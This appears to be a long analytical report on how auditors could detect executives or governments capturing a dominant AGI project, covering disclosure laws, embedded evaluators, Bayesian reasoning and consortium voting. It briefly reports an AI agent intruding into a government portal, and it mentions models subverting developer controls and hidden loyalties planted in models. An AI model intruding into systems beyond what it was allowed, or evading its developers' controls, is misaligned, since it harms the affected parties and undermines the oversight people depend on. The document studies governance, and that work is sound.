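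Expert judgement is also harder to get for an AGI project than for a country. V-Dem usually has five to ten experts rate each question about a country, and most of them live there or are citizens. The people who know the most about an AGI project work for it, often own shares in it, and have usually promised to keep its secrets.

Leaders can also learn what auditors count. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of researchers who look for suspicious patterns in the digits of election results. Once officials know about this test, they can randomise the digits. A chief executive who knows that auditors track new directors could likewise win over the existing directors instead of replacing them.

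### What a company uses before it releases it

Outsiders judging a dominant project most need to know how capable its best systems are and who can use them. These facts help determine when its leaders could defy a board or a court, but a company can keep them secret.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. They expect developers to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and automating their work is very valuable. The leading company could use its best system to extend its lead, and might then release less so that competitors learn less. Some systems might never leave the company. An internal version may also have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers use.

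Public tests of AI capabilities are a poor guide to the systems a secretive company uses internally. Suppose a developer releases each model eight months after starting to use it internally, and the time horizon of its best system doubles every four months. On release day, outsiders would be testing a model with a quarter of the time horizon of the developer's best internal system.

Testing a model shortly before its release has a similar weakness. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that also published the primer, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

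Stix and colleagues worry that deploying AI internally could let a company accumulate power without anyone noticing, and that this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. They argue from incentives and don't show that any company has done this. They also acknowledge that the public knows little about current internal use. Some companies have since disclosed more. Anthropic, for example, reported how much of its AI research Claude leads, though it chose what to measure and when to publish it.

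Developers also face commercial pressure to release good models. Anthropic has to pay for its computing contracts, so it can hardly afford to keep its best systems from customers for long. That pressure would be weaker in a project that had a rich owner or earned enough from using its systems internally, for example by designing drugs or trading on financial markets.

Stix and colleagues recommend written rules on who may use an advanced internal system, a separate body to oversee its deployment, and a report to selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins. An auditor judging the risk of capture would probably learn most from the list of users. If only the chief executive and two allies can use a model, directors may be unable to tell what those three can do.

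### What developers have to disclose

Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Several laws now cover parts of it.

| Law | What the developer must disclose | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The public | January 1, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
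| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | The public | January 1, 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | The state | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a general-purpose model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, within two weeks | The European Commission | August 2, 2025 |
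| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving such a model, without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office | August 2, 2025 |

California's framework and internal-use duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. Illinois's SB 315 adds more state requirements, and an auditor should check the enacted text for its duties and starting dates instead of assuming they match California's.

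This disclosure is mainly about harm that AI models might cause. California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover a chief executive replacing three members of a safety committee, because it is limited to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

But SB 53 could expose such a change indirectly. If a large developer materially modifies its published framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. So if the framework gives the safety committee a veto, the company can't quietly delete it. The company may well say that the new process is faster, which could be true, but outsiders would at least know to ask about the change. The company could avoid this disclosure by leaving the veto in place and appointing people who won't use it.

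SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for these reports and share them with directors at least quarterly, except with any director a report accuses. That exception could be valuable if the chief executive sits on the board.

California exempts the summaries about internal use from its public records law, so officials see them but the public doesn't. Laws elsewhere are less clear about whether they cover internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use. The EU AI Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A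 developer that uses an unreleased model only for research might argue that this exclusion applies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company could see things the company doesn't have to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access".

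Anthropic began first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

Control over the evaluators' reports has been harder to settle. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict control over publication as of October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve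 the full text.

On November 16, OpenAI named four organisations for its first phase of embedded assessments (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

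This is much less than an employee can see. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

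Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and concludes that the programme is welcome but doesn't meet Altman's pledge, though it may plausibly meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord. That seems right. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, partly because OpenAI can set different terms for each organisation. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

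The rules on conversations matter most for detecting capture. An employee who wasn't on the approved list could warn Apollo about the chief executive only with the company's knowledge, and few people would do that.

Evaluators such as Apollo are investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, not whether executives are getting around the board. Their work could still turn up evidence against executives by accident, since someone who searches training records for covert behaviour might find a hidden loyalty that an executive had put in the model. But an auditor shouldn't assume that a clean report on a model's behaviour also clears the company's leaders.

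Even a good finding may have no effect. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in decisions about development. For an evaluation to help prevent capture, somebody who can dismiss the leaders would have to read the report.

### Eighty-four days

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal. The government was among those with the most reason to know, but it didn't hear about the intrusion until September 10, 84 days later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the intrusion among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

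This case shows only how slowly outsiders can learn what has happened. It involved the conduct of an AI agent, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's leaders were escaping the checks on them, and one case can't establish a typical delay.

Legal deadlines might not prevent such delays. The 84 days run from the intrusion, but California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline start only once the developer has discovered or identified an incident. Many intrusions also fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or a serious increase in catastrophic risk.

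A similar delay could easily determine whether a check survives. In the earlier example of a safety committee losing its majority over eight months, a board that took six months to respond had two months to spare. If the board learned of the first replacement 84 days late, it would finish responding almost a month too late.

### How much a sign should change an auditor's mind

Once an auditor does learn of a suspicious step, how much it matters depends on how often the same step happens in companies that nobody is capturing. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If *p* is the probability of capture before seeing the sign, *a* is the chance of seeing it if capture is under way, and *b* is the chance of seeing it otherwise, the new probability is

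*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose leaders are capturing 5 percent of projects, or 50 out of 1,000. At one project, an auditor discovers that the chief executive has secretly switched off the records of his own use of the company's best model. If this happens in 60 percent of captures and 2 percent of other projects, it happens in 30 of the 50 captured projects and 19 of the other 950. The discovery therefore raises the probability that this project is being captured from 5 percent to 30/49, or about 61 percent.

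Suppose instead the auditor finds that the company has restricted its best model to a small group of staff. If this happens in 90 percent of captured projects and 50 percent of others, it would appear in 45 captured projects and 475 others. The probability of capture rises only to 45/520, or about 9 percent. Restricting access is the more common step in captures, but it is much weaker evidence because many companies do it for other reasons.

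Most visible decisions in a company are more like the restricted model than the missing records. Companies limit access because someone might steal the model, and Reuters reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to competitors. Companies also appoint new directors because they are growing, and move the safety team because they are reorganising. Secrecy is normal in a company, but a government would struggle to give an innocent explanation for appointing judges in secret.

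If the auditor found five independent signs, each as weak as the restricted model, the probability of capture would reach about 50 percent. But such signs are rarely independent. A company preparing to sell shares to the public might add directors, rewrite its charter and restrict what staff can say within a few months. An auditor who treated these as three independent signs would be counting the share sale three times.

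An auditor can often learn more from a detail that the innocent explanation doesn't cover. If the company restricted its model to prevent theft, it could still have let two vetted members of the safety committee use it. Suppose companies also shut out the committee in 60 percent of captures but only 5 percent of other cases. Learning that this company had done so would raise the probability of a capture from 5 percent to 39 percent. Before mentioning the committee, the auditor should also ask why the company restricted the model, since the company could otherwise easily invent a reason to fit the question.

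### What an auditor with full access could see

A well-placed auditor might see more of an AGI project than anyone sees of a state. Nobody has a complete record of what Orbán told his ministers, but a company produces filings, contracts, board minutes, messages and logs of who used which system. The documents OpenAI had to hand over in Elon Musk's lawsuit included its president's private notes.

Replacing staff with AI could even improve the record of what leaders ordered. An executive can give an employee an improper order in person without leaving a record, but an AI system needs instructions that a computer can store. The company would then have a transcript in place of a possible witness, as long as somebody kept it and the executive couldn't edit it. An auditor should therefore ask whether anyone outside the leaders' control holds a copy of the logs.

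Auditors can have all the records and still not understand them. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings often missed key details, were wrong or sounded too confident. A leader could exploit this by giving auditors everything and leaving them little time to read it.

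Full access still helps a lot, particularly when the auditor finds nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the starting probability of capture is the same 5 percent, and that an outsider would notice something suspicious in 10 percent of captures and 1 percent of other projects. Seeing nothing then lowers the probability only to 4.6 percent. If an auditor with full access would find something in 80 percent of captures and 5 percent of other projects, finding nothing lowers it to 1.1 percent. Leaders who have nothing to hide therefore have a good reason to let the auditor in.

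## Adjusting the judgement for a government-run project or an international consortium

A company's leaders can usually decide whether to let an auditor in. Secrecy laws may take that decision away from the leaders of a government-run project, and a consortium may need several governments to agree before it can admit an auditor. An auditor of either has to recheck each way in which a company differs from a state, because some of these differences shrink, vanish or reverse.

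| How a company differs from a state | In a government-run project | In a consortium |
|---|---|---|
| It has private owners | Vanishes, though contractors may do the work | Partly remains if members or investors hold shares |
| It has no electorate | Vanishes, but voters may see little | Shrinks: governments vote, citizens don't |
| Its leaders can't pack the courts | Vanishes: a head of government may appoint judges | Remains, but there may be no court at all |
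| A host state can overpower it | Reverses: the leader may command the state's forces | Remains for the project, but not for the member that hosts it |
| Few people are decisive | Shrinks if the project needs many officials | Shrinks while several governments must consent |
| Checks lag behind its AI | Remains | Grows if members have to negotiate every response |
| Outsiders see less | Grows under secrecy laws | Varies: members may see a lot and the public very little |

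Nobody has yet built a dominant AGI project of either kind, so the evidence comes from proposals and from older institutions.

### Voters and courts in a secret project

If voters remove a president over high prices, they also change who commands the government's AGI project, even if they know nothing about it. But they can't punish misconduct in the project if they don't know about it, and their representatives may not know either.

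During the Second World War, only a handful of members of Congress knew that the money they were approving paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated wasteful military spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war told him it was secret, and Truman dropped the inquiry. He got his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

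Secrecy also keeps people out of court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing, because they couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their conversations or was about to. The government kept that information secret. Anyone harmed by a classified AGI project would probably have the same problem.

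### Safeguards that lead back to the president

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the US government could oversee its own AGI project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. Staff could not train a large new model, use it internally or give it wider access to other systems until they had shown that the step was safe and a supermajority of the board had agreed. A special inspector general could audit the project. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve them.

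The paper is mainly about AI escaping control or helping people cause a catastrophe, and it excludes concentration of power from its scope. So it's worth testing the same safeguards against a president who wants to capture the project.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the board like two American nuclear safety bodies, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. One of these bodies has up to five members, with no more than three from the same party. If an AGI board had five seats, the same party limit, and a requirement of four votes to approve a training run, the president would need the vote of at least one member from outside the president's party. But if the requirement were a share of sitting members, the president could leave two seats empty and would need only three loyal members.

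Presidents can also dismiss overseers. In January 2025 Donald Trump fired about seventeen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate them, because he could have given notice and fired them again.

The board's remit leaves a gap too. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to limit the remit as far as possible to technical safety, partly so that the board doesn't become too powerful. The president could therefore use a model that had passed every checkpoint to monitor the opposition.

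Under the same proposal, the president could order an immediate halt to training. This power would help if officials or contractors were taking over the project, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning for such an "internal coup", with responses that include emergency shutdowns or military intervention. It would not help if the president were capturing the project, because he or she would be very unlikely to use it.

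### When backsliding and capture become one process

The usual argument for a government project is that the United States must beat China to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It assumes that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the few people who controlled ASI would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a successful coup far more likely. A race would also push the project to work quickly and in secret, without public input.

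Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects ASI to defeat foreign armies should also worry about what it could do at home. They don't claim that ASI would really defeat those armies. Military power abroad doesn't automatically bring control at home. American presidents have commanded nuclear weapons since 1945 without using them to stage a coup, and it is hard to see how they could have, since a bomb can't run a ministry or read the opposition's messages. AGI could do both, with fewer people in a position to refuse, so the argument is considerably stronger for AGI than it would have been for nuclear weapons.

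A chief executive who captures a company still has to deal with the state, but a president who captures a government project already heads it, so backsliding and capture can become a single process. For example, a president might replace the inspector general who audits the project with an ally. Staff then use the project's AI to work out which legislators are wavering on a bill that would let the president appoint the election commission, and what would win each of them over. The ally keeps quiet, and the bill passes. Someone rating the country's democracy would see the new commission, and someone auditing the project would see the new inspector general, but both might miss the connection.

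An auditor of a government project therefore has to monitor the state's checks as well as the project's own rules. By V-Dem's measure, Congress became a much weaker constraint on the president in 2025. An AGI board that had relied on Congress to defend it would have lost much of its protection that year, even if nobody had changed the project's rules.

### Voting in a consortium

In a consortium, governments vote, and citizens have a say only through their own government. If one member backslides, its unchecked leader therefore gets a vote in the project. Consortia often give larger members more votes and require a supermajority for important decisions.

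Suppose a consortium's five members hold 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 percent of the votes, and decisions need 67 percent. The largest member can block any decision alone, because the other four have only 60 percent between them. To pass one, it needs another 27 percent, which takes at least two partners. Any two are enough, unless one has 15 percent and the other 10, which would bring the total to only 65.

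Nine combinations of members can pass a decision, and all nine include the largest member. The member with 10 percent of the votes is needed in only one of them, where it joins just the two largest members, so it has much less than 10 percent of the influence.

The default when members fail to agree also matters. If the project needs 67 percent approval to train each new model, the members with 20 and 15 percent can together block training. If training continues until 67 percent vote to stop it, the largest member can keep it going alone.

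### Arbitration and immunity

A member that thinks another has broken the treaty usually has to negotiate or go to arbitration, where both sides agree to accept the decision of arbitrators they helped choose. Ordinary people typically can't start either process. National courts may not help them, because treaties and national laws often give international organisations immunity from lawsuits. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld the UN's immunity.

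Some international bodies have less protection from lawsuits. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the World Bank's private-sector lending arm over some commercial activities. But the Indian villagers who brought the case later lost because their complaint was mainly about conduct in India.

Immunity has a sensible purpose, which is to prevent a host country from controlling an international organisation through its courts. But in an AGI consortium, it could also protect the project's leaders from everyone except the member governments. An auditor should check whether the founding treaty gives staff or outsiders a way to challenge the leaders, since there may be no other way to do so.

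### Intelsat, 1964 to 1973

One precedent for such a consortium is Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreement that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed in August 1964. The agreement gave each member votes according to its expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent.

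The most important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent of the total. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States also needed some European support. For budgets, launches and a few other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans couldn't block those decisions forever.

In practice members made most decisions unanimously. But the United States had a large technological lead, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they didn't have the technology.

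The interim agreement required the members to negotiate a permanent one. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American share of votes at 40 percent and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. The United States, the dominant member, therefore gave up its majority, as it had expected to when it signed the interim agreement.

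This was easier than it would be with AGI. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, the United States mainly wanted control over early decisions such as which type of satellite to use, and communications satellites couldn't help their owner overpower the other members. Even so, American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance in AGI were growing, the United States might be less willing to trade future influence for control now.

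### How powerful members get their way informally

Unanimous decisions can hide very unequal influence. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) divides power into three kinds. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Structural power comes from having a good alternative to the organisation, such as acting alone. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for instance by lobbying the organisation's head or influencing its agenda.

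In Stone's account, formal rules decide most things in ordinary times. When a powerful member cares intensely about an issue, the others let it take temporary control, because it might otherwise leave. In return, they get more formal power the rest of the time than their strength would justify.

The main example in Stone's *Controlling Institutions* is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. The United States has about 17 percent of the votes, but Stone argues that it can control the IMF when the stakes are high, because the executive board is weak and American officials have a back channel to the management. In early 1995, for example, the United States pressed the IMF to lend Mexico $17.8 billion, the IMF's largest loan up to then. Several European directors abstained in protest, but the loan went through.

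Scholars disagree about how much power explains departures from formal rules. Stone notes that Kleine, who studied lawmaking in the European Union, found that governments depart from the rules mainly to accommodate each other's political difficulties at home. An unwritten practice in a consortium therefore doesn't prove that one member is in charge.

Stone also expects informal control to be easier where executives have wide discretion and harder where judges decide, since judges have to give legal reasons. Rapid progress is a good reason to give an AGI project's director more discretion, but doing so would also give the strongest member more opportunities to influence the project privately.

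The United States can't keep taking temporary control of the IMF, because other members might stop participating and the organisation would lose its legitimacy. This restrains the United States only as long as it needs the other members. If one member of an AGI consortium gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would no longer need the others, and its temporary control could become permanent.

### Who hosts the computers

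In the five-member example, suppose that the member with 40 percent hosts all the computers. The other four refuse to approve a training run, but the host sends police to the data centre and orders the staff to start the run anyway. The others can go to arbitration, but they can't switch off computers in another country. Their votes matter only if the host still needs something from them, such as chipmaking equipment or researchers.

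William MacAskill proposes some physical safeguards in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. The United States and eight allies would found the project, with half of its computing in the United States and half in the other countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

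These safeguards would make a seizure harder, though a host might disconnect the kill switches first. Encryption protects stored weights, but the project has to decrypt a model somewhere to run it, so a host might be able to copy the weights from its own machines. Keeping half the computers abroad is the hardest safeguard to get around, but the host would still have the other half. Kill switches could also let a member whose government had been captured threaten to shut the project down.

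Under the same proposal, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. The draft treaty also counts the limits on the AI's instructions as a major decision, and suggests that these limits should stop the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

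The requirement for founders to agree may be the main check on the United States. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, the other founders would hold 15 percent, and 10 percent would go to countries that followed the project's rules. Investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent, and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5 percent, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself.

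### The case for a temporary coalition of democracies

In Forethought's note on AGI and world government, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a coalition to a single government because the other members could oppose one whose government became more authoritarian. Forethought's proposal adds that members would demand checks because they feared one another. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so most of a group are less likely to want this than a single leader is. The protection is weaker if the members depend on the host or face the same political pressures, because they would then tend to act alike, just as colleagues who hear the same explanation tend to make the same decision.

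MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a body that includes every country. They doubt that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. But a member can stop being a democracy after it joins, as V-Dem judged Hungary had within the European Union. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights but has no procedure for expelling it, so the founders of an AGI consortium would need to agree in advance on what to do about such a member.

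They also recommend fixing each country's share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country might use AGI to create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote everyone else.

Finally, they want the arrangement to be temporary, since people would be better able to design a permanent one later, with the help of AGI. MacAskill's draft treaty sets a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. If the AI's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double 15 times in five years, and one member might gain a decisive advantage well before the deadline.

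The deadline also does little if the interim rules continue when talks fail, because the member those rules favour can stall. That member would have more reason to negotiate if the project's permission to train new models expired at the deadline, but this would work only if the other members could still enforce the expiry.

### Losing the rivals

Hadshar has also argued, with Tom Davidson, against putting all Western AGI development into one project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they point out that rival developers have the expertise to recognise each other's malpractice and an incentive to expose it. With a single project, fewer independent experts could discover that somebody had given its models a hidden loyalty. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI.

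A single project would probably work more closely with the US government too, if only because there is just one president to deal with. That would leave fewer independent centres of power. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merged project could have internal checks, but think its leaders could abandon them more easily than a company could get rid of its competitors. They conclude that centralising is probably harmful overall, though they are very unsure.

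This doesn't contradict the case for a coalition. MacAskill and Hadshar ask which kind of project would be best if the first one might become a world government, and they say that other considerations could outweigh their answer. Forethought's proposal lists concentration of power among the main reservations about choosing an international project over well-regulated companies.

Rivals can also pressure each other to neglect safety, and MacAskill wants one project to have a monopoly largely so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. But his proposal would also bar members from training comparable models elsewhere without approval. Governments might then have to oversee the project using AI that the project supplied. A consortium could keep some of the benefit of competition by having separate teams in different countries build models and test each other's, as long as no single director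 controlled all the teams.

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a way to involve other countries without a merger. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and people around the world could buy shares in them. The plan is also meant to reduce the risk of expropriation, which would reassure foreign investors but could make it harder for the host state to intervene if a company's leaders escaped the checks on their power. If the founders kept as large a share of the votes as Musk has at SpaceX, foreign shareholders would receive part of the profits but couldn't remove the company's leaders.
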